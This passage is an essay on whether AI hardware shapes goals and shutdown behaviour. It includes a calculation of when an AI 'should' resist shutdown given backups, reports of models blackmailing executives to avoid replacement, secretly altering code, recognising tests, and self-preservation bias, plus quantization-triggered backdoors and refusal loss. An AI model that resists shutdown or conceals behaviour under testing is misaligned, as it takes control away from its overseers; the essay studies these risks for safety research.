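Mortal computation is a harder case for the argument, because it relies on properties of the hardware that nobody has specified. Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton's idea. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary Turing computation that outsiders don't fully know. An imitation then exists in principle, though it may be impossible to find without measuring the device. On the second, the computation is of a kind that no Turing machine carries out. This would be a bigger problem for the argument, but Kleiner also notes that different computations can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so the imitator can use a different method if only behaviour matters.

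The imitator also needs enough memory and time. Some recent analog chips solve systems of equations in microseconds because all their components work at once. It is not known whether a digital machine can always imitate other hardware with only a modest slowdown, and it is widely believed that it cannot do so for quantum computers. A slow imitation of a fast agent may behave very differently from the original. For example, a robot that takes 100 seconds to work out how to catch a ball will miss it. Hardware can therefore rule out some policies in practice, but it does so based on how much computation they need, and a policy for hoarding keys may need no more than a policy for opening chests.

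One could also deny that behaviour settles what an agent wants, perhaps because wanting requires conscious experience. Kleiner argues that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal computation, which gives some reason to doubt that a digital imitation would feel anything. This could matter a lot for the welfare of AI systems, but it matters less for safety, because an imitation could hoard keys whether or not it felt anything.

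### Intelligence doesn't settle the goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. This also suggests that a change of hardware need not change what an AI wants. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve opposite ends equally well. If a programmer reverses the sign of a chess engine's score, the engine will search just as deeply for ways to lose.

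The main objection is that some goals may be irrational in themselves. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain that will come on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This seems like a failure of reason. If there are truths about what is worth wanting, a sufficiently intelligent AI might discover them and change its goals to match.

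Bostrom can accept that such preferences are irrational. He replies that an agent could be irrational in this sense and still be extremely good at planning. That seems enough for questions about safety, because the danger of a wrong goal comes from the planning. If the objection did succeed, it would count against using weaker hardware to make AI safer, since a less intelligent AI would be less likely to discover what is worth wanting.

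The "almost" in the thesis allows for systems too simple to represent a given goal, and for an agent that wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also thinks we can sometimes predict an AI's goals, for example if its designers succeed in giving it the goals they intend or if it inherits its goals from a human brain. The orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, not which ones a particular training process will produce. The better argument that hardware matters is about training.

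### Hardware affects how AI systems learn

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Researchers knew about backpropagation by the 1980s, but deep networks became practical much later, when people began to train them on graphics processors. These chips, designed for video games, happened to be very good at doing many multiplications in parallel.

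If analog hardware became common, other learning methods might replace backpropagation, which works poorly on circuits with many unknown quirks. Local learning rules suit these circuits better because they adjust each weight using only the signals at its two ends. The question is whether a different rule would find a different solution to the same task.

It certainly can in very small networks. Consider a unit with one input for "yellow" and another for "line". In training, as in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the reward is always a yellow line, so both inputs are 1 and the unit must learn to output 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 will do. Gradient descent, the usual method, shifts every weight a little at each step. Starting from zero, it ends with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. A cruder rule, which adjusts one weight until the error stops falling before it moves on to the next, ends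 with 1 for "yellow" and 0 for "line". Both learners are perfect in training, but given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the gradient learner is indifferent and the cruder one chooses the gem.

Noise can also affect the choice. Suppose the weights on a chip fluctuate at random, by 20% for yellow and 10% for line. The average squared error is then:

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + 0.2² × w₁² + 0.1² × w₂²

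This is smallest when w₁ is about 0.2 and w₂ is about 0.8, so a learner that minimises it will prefer the red line. On a chip where the noise levels of the two components were swapped, it would prefer the gem. The reward and the training data are the same in both cases, so the preference depends entirely on which component is noisier.

Hardware could, in principle, influence the goals an AI develops. But the simulation argument applies to training as well. Once engineers know that a certain pattern of noise leads to better goals, they can add the same noise while training on a digital machine. The special hardware would only be necessary if simulating it took too much computation, or if nobody could work out which property of the chip was responsible for the better goals.

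There is some direct evidence that more realistic local rules differ from backpropagation. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured and it hears nothing, but it can still smell the fish. Ideally, the bear should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

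A network with a single hidden unit is enough to compare the methods. The river activates the hidden unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and all three weights start at 1. Backpropagation traces the error back through the hidden unit and reduces both the weight from the river and the weight to the sound. With small steps, the expected smell falls by half as much as the expected sound. In predictive coding, a local method, the hidden unit first settles at the value that best fits the river and the actual sound and smell, here ⅔ instead of 1. The weights change only after that. The weight to the smell rises a little, which makes up for most of the reduction in the weight from the river, so the expected smell falls by only a seventh as much as the expected sound.

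It isn't obvious which behaviour would be safer. If developers corrected one bad habit in an AI, a method with fewer side effects would be less likely to damage its good habits, but it might also be less likely to remove other bad habits with the same underlying cause. Predictive coding also doesn't require analog hardware. Digital machines can run it, though they have to calculate the settling process step by step, whereas a suitable circuit would settle by itself.

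Hinton's forward-forward algorithm also avoids backpropagation. It uses two forward passes to train each layer to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to fake ones. On a standard test with handwritten digits, Hinton reported about the same error rate as backpropagation, roughly 1.4%, after about three times as many passes through the data. On several other small problems, the algorithm generalised slightly less well. These results reveal little about goals, because two networks can have the same error rate while relying on different features of the input.

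Nobody seems to have tested whether learning rules that suit analog hardware lead to different goals. A reasonable experiment would train agents on the yellow-line maze, some with backpropagation and some with a local rule, and then give them a choice between the gem and the red line. It would need several agents of each kind, because agents that differ only in their random starting weights may also choose differently. Another group could use backpropagation with simulated device noise, to separate the effect of the noise from that of the learning rule. The experiment doesn't require an analog chip. Until someone runs such an experiment, we have a plausible way that hardware could affect goals, but no evidence about how large the effect is and no particular reason to expect it to favour goals people would like.

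### Would artificial hardware pull AI towards its own needs?

The philosopher Forrest Landry has a much more pessimistic view of how hardware affects goals, which Remmelt Ellen has helped to explain and promote in discussions of AI safety. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, named after the theory, describes it as the claim that advanced AI will gradually change under evolutionary pressure to expand, and will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life. It applies to AI that can maintain itself without people. The main steps, adapted from the longer chain in *What if alignment is not enough*, are:

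1. A self-sufficient AI consists of many pieces of hardware and code, which it has to maintain and replace.
2. These parts change in ways that the AI can't fully predict, because its sensors and its models of the world are limited.
3. Some changes happen to help the parts involved to last, grow or multiply, and so they become more common.
4. Preventing this would take more control than any system could have.
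5. Over time, the AI therefore creates conditions that suit its own hardware, and these conditions are deadly to people.
6. Artificial systems outcompete living things, which die out.

Machines and people do have different physical needs. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's argument for general readers, gives a range of 500 to 3,000°C for reactions involving silica, compared with −100 to 500°C for carbon compounds. Machines also do better without the oxygen that people breathe, because it corrodes them.

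Landry's process is different from Bostrom's idea that intelligent agents will pursue similar instrumental goals. Bostrom's agents work out that resources would be useful, while Landry's process needs no plan. The parasite toxoplasma changes its host's behaviour in a way that helps the parasite spread, although neither intends this. Similarly, an AI that started with good goals might change because some of its parts were better than others at getting copied.

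Most of the disagreement is about whether enough control is impossible. *What if alignment is not enough* leaves out the proof of this step and aims only to show that the argument is plausible. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, a supporter replied that people first needed to spend time understanding the overall shape of the argument. That may be true, but so far critics have not received a proof they can check for the claim that safe AI of this kind is impossible in principle.

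Critics also reply that small errors don't have to build up. Engineers run some very complicated systems with very low failure rates, using backups to correct errors. If each of three copies of a bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a majority vote is wrong only about three times in a trillion. A very intelligent AI should be able to do this at least as well as people.

Landry's supporters accept that error correction works for bits. They worry about changes that the AI makes on purpose, such as learning something new or installing a better component. The AI can use a backup to confirm that the new code is an exact copy, but not that its effects over the next century will be harmless. They cite the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight despite procedures that should have prevented it. This is a reasonable worry about any system that keeps redesigning itself,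 but it shows only that control sometimes fails, not that it must eventually fail so badly that everyone dies. An AI could also test changes slowly, reverse many of them, or decline to make the riskiest ones.

One critic suspected that the argument works only over an infinite time, but its supporters deny this, and Landry has estimated that the process would take less than 500 years. Even so, an AI that cared about people would have some time to notice the problem. A commenter compared it to a villager who learns that he will turn into a werewolf and kills himself to protect his neighbours. Supporters replied that the AI might instead decide that caring about people was hopeless and pursue something else. But an agent doesn't usually give up a final goal because it is hard to achieve, so this reply seems to assume that the AI's goals have already changed.

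Landry's argument also has an economic version. If people have no labour or ideas that an advanced AI needs, it has nothing to gain by preserving an environment in which they can live. A reader of the summary objected that this only restates the usual problem of giving an AI the right goals. An AI that cares about people would have a reason to keep them alive even if they had nothing it needed. A defender of Landry's view replied that two agents can stay aligned only to the extent that they share a metabolism, meaning the way they get and use energy and materials. But people and tigers have very similar metabolisms without being aligned, and shared needs can make competition for the same resources worse.

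Even if the whole argument were right, it would not favour analog chips over digital ones, since both need factories that are hostile to life. According to the summary, carbon-based chips would be less toxic but would still compete with people for resources. Mortal hardware might slow the process down, because natural selection depends on inheritance, and differences between devices would keep a useful change in one from transferring exactly to the next. But those differences would also make it harder to check that a replacement still had the original goals.

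### Hinton's hope for AI that cares

Hinton himself now looks to motives for a solution. BetaKit reported that at a conference in Toronto in 2026, he proposed that developers train AI to have "maternal instincts". A baby has a great deal of influence over its far more intelligent mother because she cares about it. Hinton wants AI to care about people more than it cares about itself, and he thinks it is a mistake to imagine a superintelligent AI as an executive assistant that takes orders. He also thinks that only AIs that care about people in this way could protect them from rogue ones.

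Hinton's proposal is a direct answer to the economic version of Landry's argument, because babies have nothing to trade either. It is also motivation selection in Bostrom's sense, and it doesn't depend on what the AI runs on. Human mothers have brains and hormones that evolved over millions of years, but Hinton suggests that training could produce something similar in a machine. He called the proposal the best he could do so far. He put the risk that AI will wipe out humanity at less than 15%, and called this estimate optimistic.

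It isn't clear how anyone would train an AI to care. Rewarding it for caring behaviour raises the problem of the keys and chests again, because an AI that valued people's approval might behave the same way during training as one that valued their wellbeing. Developers would have to put the AI in situations where gaining people's approval and improving their wellbeing require different actions, and watch what it does. The repeatability of digital hardware helps with such tests, and Kiener and colleagues add that consistent logs make it easier for people to notice when a system is going wrong and to intervene.

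## Would an AI that cannot be copied try harder to survive?

An AI can have a reason to protect its own existence without valuing that existence for its own sake. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so he expected it to resist shutdown unless its designers took special precautions. He also expected it to break into other machines and make copies of itself. Staying in operation is an instrumental goal for this robot, and the same reasoning applies to an AI that wants to cure diseases or collect keys.

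Bostrom made a similar argument in *The superintelligent will*, but added that a software agent that can easily copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal keeps running. An AI on mortal hardware can't rely on having copies. Copying it may be slow and expensive rather than impossible, but that makes little difference if it will be shut down within hours.

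### What a backup is worth

Suppose an AI has a single goal, which it will either achieve or not, and its operators are about to shut it down. If it complies, there is a probability b that a backup will run later and achieve the goal. If it resists, it succeeds with probability p and goes on to achieve the goal itself. If it fails, the operators destroy the backups. Its chances of achieving the goal are:

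comply: b

resist: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Resisting is the better choice when p is greater than b. If b is 0.9, the AI should comply unless it has more than a 90% chance of winning. If there can be no backup, b is 0, and the AI should resist even with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Uncopyable hardware prevents the AI from escaping to another machine, but it may strengthen the AI's motive to try other means of survival.

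The example assumes that the AI cares only about its goal, that it is sure to achieve the goal if it survives, that resisting has no downside unless it fails, and that the operators delete every backup after a failed attempt. The result depends heavily on the last assumption, because a backup discourages resistance only if resisting would put the backup at risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operators would keep the backups after a failed attempt. With b at 0.9, resisting is then worthwhile when p is above about 0.82. If the operators would always keep the backups, resisting is worthwhile at any p above 0, just as it is for an AI that has no backups.

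*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. The agent faces no penalty if its attempt at prevention fails. Thornley uses six assumptions about how the agent forms preferences and plans ahead to prove that it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed.

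To see what a backup does here, suppose the chance that someone presses the button is 0.8 if the agent leaves it alone and 0.3 if the agent interferes. Interfering raises the agent's chance of achieving its goal by:

(0.8 − 0.3) × (1 − b)

This gain is 0.05 if b is 0.9, and 0.5 if b is 0. On Thornley's assumptions either gain is enough, so the agent interferes with or without a backup. But he also assumes that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. If it disliked tampering as much as a 0.1 drop in its chance of success, it would leave the button alone when it had a backup and interfere when it had none.

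Thorstad doubts that arguments of this kind establish much without further premises. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and showing that survival is useful for one goal doesn't show that it serves all of them together. His example is his dog, who picks something up on a walk and drops it when asked, although he would rather eat it. This seems right, so the calculation applies most directly to an AI that already cares too little about its operators' wishes.

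Such an AI may have no useful backup on digital hardware either, because developers who discovered that a digital model had a dangerous goal would presumably delete it or at least never run it again. Its b would therefore also be close to 0. Hardware makes the biggest difference in more routine cases, such as an upgrade after which the old model stays in storage.

Likewise, b is not always 0 for an AI that no one can copy. Many analog components keep their settings without power, so switching off the device may only pause the AI. Someone else may also achieve the AI's goal. If a household robot's goal is a clean kitchen and its owner has already bought a replacement, b is close to 1 whatever the hardware. The goals most likely to be lost with the device are those that nobody else shares, including some that people would not want achieved.

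The hardware also affects p. Suppose a digital AI has a 50% chance of surviving if it resists, because it might send its weights elsewhere, while an uncopyable one has a 2% chance. In a routine upgrade with b at 0.9, the digital AI complies, but the uncopyable one resists because it has no backup. If the operators intend permanent removal, both resist, and the digital AI is 25 times as likely to survive. With these made-up numbers, uncopyable hardware leads to more attempts at resistance but makes success much less likely when the AI faces permanent removal. Failed attempts could still do harm. An AI that expected resistance to have poor odds would also have a reason to improve them in advance, for example by making itself difficult to replace.

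### Machines organised around persisting

For the chess robot, survival is a means to something else. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, treat survival as central to intelligence. Their mortal computer must do much more than depend on a single device, as Hinton's does. It must maintain certain states, such as a safe temperature, and it acts to get the resources it needs. It also keeps revising its beliefs, connections and physical structure. They think such an agent's behaviour comes from "a primal impetus to preserve its identity".

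Their account uses the free energy principle, which Friston developed as a theory of the brain. Anything that lasts spends most of its time in a limited range of conditions, as a fish is nearly always in water. One can therefore treat dangerous conditions as improbable for that kind of thing and measure how surprising each one is by −log(probability). Using natural logarithms, if a machine's internal model gives a normal temperature a probability of 0.95, the surprise is about 0.05. If it gives overheating a probability of 0.001, the surprise is about 6.9. Calculating surprise exactly is usually too hard, so the machine reduces variational free energy, which is never lower than the surprise. It can do this by improving its predictions or by acting, such as by turning on a fan.

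Ororbia and Friston note that, strictly speaking, if something persists, the principle lets us describe it as though it were gathering evidence for its own existence. It doesn't follow that every chip governed by the principle will resist being switched off. The needs in their definition of a mortal computer are a separate requirement, and a designer would have to choose them for an artificial machine.

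Some of their examples are also very simple. The homeostat, an electromechanical device built by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, kept a variable within a set range by trying new switch settings until one worked. It could adapt to physical damage, but it had no model of its operators or of what they might do to it. A machine needs something like such a model before it can plan to prevent a shutdown.

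A machine that could plan, and whose final goal was to keep its own body going, would be harder to switch off than Omohundro's chess robot. The chess robot could accept a replacement that plays chess equally well. A copy elsewhere would not keep the first machine's body going, so b is 0 for that machine even if copying is easy.

Ororbia and Friston argue for mortal computers because they expect them to use less energy and offer a route to general intelligence. Their case isn't based on safety, but they do hope that such a machine would be able to "care" about others and might develop empathy. In the same passage, they suggest that it might also be able to break its own rules, which is less reassuring. Their ethical discussion is mostly about whether these machines would have moral status and rights. If the machines did, people would have a moral reason to hesitate before switching one off.

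### Could vulnerability lead to concern for others?

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots that keep their own bodies within safe limits, as animals do through homeostasis. Soft materials full of sensors would let a robot detect threats to its body in much more detail than a rigid shell does. Man and Damasio argued that a robot with a body at risk would have a stake in what it did, and might develop something equivalent to feelings.

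In *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023), Christov-Moore and colleagues extended this idea to empathy. They worried about AI that can work out what people feel without being moved by it, rather like a human sociopath. They suggested building an AI that is itself vulnerable and learns to relate other people's states to its own. Such an AI might be reluctant to cause damage because it knows what damage is like.

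Both papers are proposals, and neither reports a robot that cares about anyone. Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven did build a simpler system for *Need is All You Need* (2022), a neural network that classified images such as handwritten digits. What the network perceived could speed up or slow down its learning, so it benefited from recognising the images correctly. It adapted better than ordinary networks when the experimenters kept changing which labels went with which images. The experiment did not test caring about others, because there was no one else for the network to care about.

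Naoto Yoshida and Man came closer to testing empathy in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). They used reinforcement learning to train simulated agents that each had to maintain an internal state. In some versions an agent could observe its partner's state, and in others the partner's distress directly worsened the agent's own. Across three simple environments, agents learned to help only when their states were coupled in this second way.

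A little arithmetic shows why observation wasn't enough. Suppose that giving away some food makes an agent's own hunger worse by 1 unit and relieves its partner's by 3. If the agent feels a fraction k of its partner's hunger, its overall gain from sharing is:

3k − 1

This is positive only if k is above one third. An agent with k = 0 loses by sharing, even if it can see its partner's hunger. Its own vulnerability increases the loss, because it needs the food it gives away.

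Vulnerability may give an agent an internal state that can be coupled to its partner's, but the coupling is what makes the agent help. Designers can simulate both vulnerability and coupling on a digital computer. They would also have to ensure that the agent couldn't relieve its distress more easily in another way, such as by moving away from its partner or blocking the signal. The hope for artificial empathy is therefore only a weak reason to use uncopyable hardware, which on its own would give an agent a fear of loss but no concern for others.

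### Digital models and the threat of replacement

No one has built an analog AI capable enough to plan to avoid its own destruction, so the existing tests use digital language models. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Agentic Misalignment* describes tests of 16 of them. Each model managed email at a fictional company, and the emails it read showed that an executive intended to replace the model that day and was having an affair. The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the only way to prevent the replacement.

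In one version, the model had instructions to promote American interests, while its replacement would have the opposite priorities. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. In another version, the model had no assigned goal and, according to the emails, its replacement had exactly the same priorities. Claude Opus 4 still used blackmail in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1 never did. None of the models used blackmail when they faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals.

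A replacement with the same priorities is like a backup with a high b. GPT-4.1 behaved much as the calculation predicts, but Claude Opus 4 mostly didn't. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement, which would lower their estimate of b, while others asserted that self-preservation was critical. The comparison is confounded because the version with a like-minded replacement also removed the assigned goal. A better experiment would keep the goal fixed and vary both the chance the model is told a backup has of completing it and the chance that resistance would work.

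A less dramatic test leads to a similar conclusion. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a company should replace an AI system with one that had slightly better test scores. Each model answered the same 1,000 questions twice, once as the current system and once as its proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of questions on which the model favoured the system it was playing both times. Of 23 models, 13 had a rate above 40%.

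The models might only have been arguing for whichever side they were on, so Migliarini and colleagues also asked them to judge as outsiders. In the role of the newcomer, the models tended to agree with the judgements they made as outsiders, but in the role of the current system, the most biased models often disagreed with them. Still, no model's own future was at stake, and the models only gave advice.

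Migliarini and colleagues also tried describing the newcomer as a fine-tuned version of the current system, meaning one that developers had trained further. This reduced the rate from 76.6% to 67.9% in one version of the Qwen3 model. In a version that reasons at length before it answers, the rate fell from 33.2% to 16.7%, although repeated runs varied so much that part of the fall may be noise. One would expect the rate to fall if a closely related successor counts as a partial backup, but also if the models had picked up human ideas about identity from their training text.

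Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5%. But when Migliarini and colleagues used real models' names and scores, it accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with lower reported scores. Its low rate may therefore reflect a habit of deferring rather than good judgement, though deference might be good enough for an operator who is able to switch the model off.

Researchers can also deliberately train self-preservation into a model. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on sample answers in which an AI treats its continued operation as worth preserving. In one answer, an AI asked whether it is alive says that it isn't, biologically, and then explains why it matters that it keeps running. The researchers tested the models in 36 new scenarios, and the effect was strongest after training on answers of this kind.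 One model, acting as a university help-desk assistant during an account migration, argued clearly for its own continuation but didn't refuse instructions or deceive anyone.

Anthropic believes the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. The company changed its safety training, and its *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this test. If this explanation is right, the behaviour came more from the models' training text than from any calculation about backups.

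It is hard to know how far the improvement extends beyond the test. In its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says that the model often recognised the scenarios as tests and that the company doesn't trust the results to represent real extreme situations. Recognition clearly mattered for the older Claude Opus 4. When researchers asked it to decide before acting whether its situation was real, it used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it decided the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it decided it was being evaluated. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the progress on blackmail but reports other failures in newer models from several companies, such as secretly altering code to defeat an experiment that the model objected to.

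*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on models released up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious limitations. The studies used artificial crises, and the models may have been playing a role or following instructions. The studies also did not test quieter strategies, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources well in advance, which might suit an AI that is unlikely to win an open confrontation.

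These models all ran on digital hardware, so an AI doesn't have to be mortal to resist replacement. An analog AI that learned from the same text would presumably pick up some of the same habits. Its developers could try the same kind of corrective training, though they would have to train each device separately.

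## What happens to a model's values when it is moved to new hardware or fixed in it?

Developers already move trained models to hardware that stores their weights less precisely, usually so that the models fit on a phone or laptop. Researchers have begun to measure whether these models still refuse harmful requests. Their results are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether new hardware changes a trained model's values, although almost all of the results come from digital machines.

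### How hardware changes a weight

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. Language models usually use 16 bits per weight. A typical 4-bit copy divides the weights into groups of 64 and allows only 16 values in each group. If the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45, the 16 values are 0.05 apart, so a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15, and no weight moves by more than 0.025. With 8 bits there are 256 values, and the largest possible error is about 0.0015.

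Rounding happens once, and every copy of the resulting file has the same errors. An analog chip adds errors that differ from chip to chip. According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), most of the error comes from imprecise writing of the weights and from the converters between digital and analog signals. *ROMER* (2026), which fits its noise model to measurements from a real chip, also includes heat and disturbances during reading. At time t, the chip in effect uses the weight:

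w(t) = w + write error + drift(t) + read noise(t)

The write error stays the same until someone reprograms the component, while the read noise is different every time. Drift is a gradual change in between. In phase-change memory, a common material for analog weights, conductance falls roughly as a power of time:

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

If ν is 0.05, a component has about 56% of the conductance ten weeks after writing that it had after one minute. The chip can correct for the average loss by scaling up its outputs, but a component with a ν of 0.04 will then be 12% too high, and one with a ν of 0.06 will be 11% too low.

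Some analog errors don't come from any single weight. In the IBM paper *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, Luquin and Mackin (2025) found that the most significant circuit error was voltage loss along the wires, which depends on all the inputs the chip is receiving at that moment. Fine-tuning a network with simple random noise made it resilient to read noise but helped less with voltage loss.

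### Refusal after quantization

A quantized model can give good ordinary answers and still lose much of its tendency to refuse. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and format, based on six models with up to about 7 billion weights. He measured the quality of ordinary answers, for example by their similarity to reference texts, and tested refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and bias. The largest losses of refusal came from AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. In 7 of 11 models quantized in these ways, quality held up or improved while refusal fell by more than 10 percentage points:

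| Model | Method | Change in answer quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |

The number of bits doesn't explain these losses. In another common family of formats, the versions with about 4 to 8 bits changed refusal rates by less than 3 points, as judged by a language model, while the largest changes were about 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. Truthfulness and bias were also hard to predict. Kadadekar compared every quality measure with every safety measure, and each of the 36 pairs moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. No human checked the language model's labels,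 although a second language model agreed with 89.9% of them.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In one test, each model received 562 harmful requests, with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 18.0% of cases at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits, as scored by an automatic judge. By Kaya's own labels, the increase was 19.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

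In the other test, the models wrote their own replies to 400 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. At 4 bits it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either test.

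The two studies seem to disagree about Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that the model refused much less after AWQ, but AWQ made no significant difference in Kaya's jailbreak test. The studies used different prompts and different quantization software. According to Kaya, each quantized version has its own rounding errors, so audits of different versions of the same model can disagree.

### Why the pattern of errors matters

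Kaya tested this explanation by adding artificial errors to the weights. Some were the real rounding errors in shuffled order, and others were random numbers of the same overall size. The average shift across six such versions was small for both models. When he reversed the sign of every real error, the estimated shift also reversed, and when he scaled the errors up or down, the shift grew or shrank roughly in proportion.

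Simple calculus predicts this pattern. Let m be the margin by which refusing beats complying at the start of a reply. If weight i has a small error e_i, the margin changes by about:

Δm ≈ Σ_i e_i × ∂m/∂w_i

Doubling the errors doubles the sum, and reversing their signs reverses its sign. Suppose 10,000 weights each contribute a change of 0.001. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. If 5,100 push towards compliance and 4,900 towards refusal, the total is 0.2 towards compliance, and if they all push the same way it is 10. A slight bias in the errors can therefore have a larger effect than random noise. Such a shift changes the answer only for requests where the margin was already small.

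A quick check of how well a model predicts ordinary text can miss changes in its behavior. With errors half the real size, Llama-3.2-3B predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks was already 5.8 percentage points lower. None of Kaya's measurements predict which versions will shift, and he recommends comparing each one with its original.

### Changed answers and changed goals

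A different refusal rate doesn't mean that the model has a different goal. These tests count replies to single requests, and neither study includes situations where the old and new goals would lead to different actions. Kadadekar also looked at the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusal. It was nearly the same in every quantized model he examined, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.97 (1 would mean an identical direction). The models that refused less may still have represented harmful requests much as before but had a lower threshold for answering them.

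These changes are also unintended. An engineer can't reliably make a model more cautious by picking a coarser number format, because the same format may make the next model less cautious. The engineer could search for weight errors that increase refusal, but that amounts to editing the weights, which is possible on any digital computer.

An attacker can choose the change in advance. Both Kadadekar and Kaya cite work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave once someone quantizes them. In the group of weights described earlier, 0.124 rounds down to 0.10 and 0.126 rounds up to 0.15, so a difference of 0.002 that hardly matters in the original becomes 0.05 in the copy. An attacker with billions of weights to adjust this way can hide misbehavior that appears only in the quantized copy. Testing only the original would miss it, so a safety test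 has to use the same number format as the final product.

### From rounding errors to analog noise

Researchers working on analog hardware have mostly studied whether a model stays accurate. For example, *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) ran several language models with simulated noise based on measurements of hundreds of chips. It tested them on text prediction, science questions, physical common sense and mathematics. Kadadekar's results suggest that a model could do well on tests like these and still refuse far less often than it did before.

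Kaya's artificial errors are a rough guide to what analog write errors might do, since both are largely random. Their average effect was close to zero, but the jailbreak compliance rate of individual versions of Llama-3.2-3B changed by between -7.3 and +6.5 points. The six results have a standard deviation of about 5 points. If analog chips varied by the same amount around zero, about one in twenty would differ from the original by more than 10 points. Six results are too few for a good estimate, part of the spread is measurement noise, and real write errors could be larger or smaller than Kaya's. Still, some chips in a large batch would probably comply with noticeably more jailbreaks than the model their developers tested, and drift would probably change which chips did.

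Engineers can train a model to cope with the errors, but they then have a new model to test. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) describes a method that keeps the original weights fixed on the analog chip and trains a small set of extra weights to compensate for the chip's faults. The paper reports better predictions of unseen text under noise. The same training could restore a model's accuracy but not its refusals, unless the developers also include refusals in the training data.

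### Does repeatability make digital AI easier to align?

Kiener and colleagues expect digital AI to conform more reliably to particular values than analog AI because it is repeatable. They point out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. An analog system would have to be demonstrably stable as it ages and as its surroundings change. Its operators would also need simple tolerances and on-the-spot checks to detect when it had drifted too far.

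Kaya's results partly support the case for repeatability. When he generated 100 replies twice from the same digital weights, both models he checked produced identical text, so he could be confident that later differences came from his changes to the weights. On an analog chip, some replies would probably have differed even if the weights had not been changed. The judge also gave an 8-bit copy a different label on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, depending on the model, even though the copy's overall rate of harmful replies hardly changed.

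Repeatability also reduces the amount of testing needed. Measuring a compliance rate near 50% to within 5 points takes about 400 prompts. A developer with 10,000 identical digital chips can run those prompts once. With 10,000 analog chips that all differ, the developer needs 4 million replies and has to repeat the tests as the chips drift. A factory could automate the tests, but they would only detect changes in the behaviour that the prompts cover.

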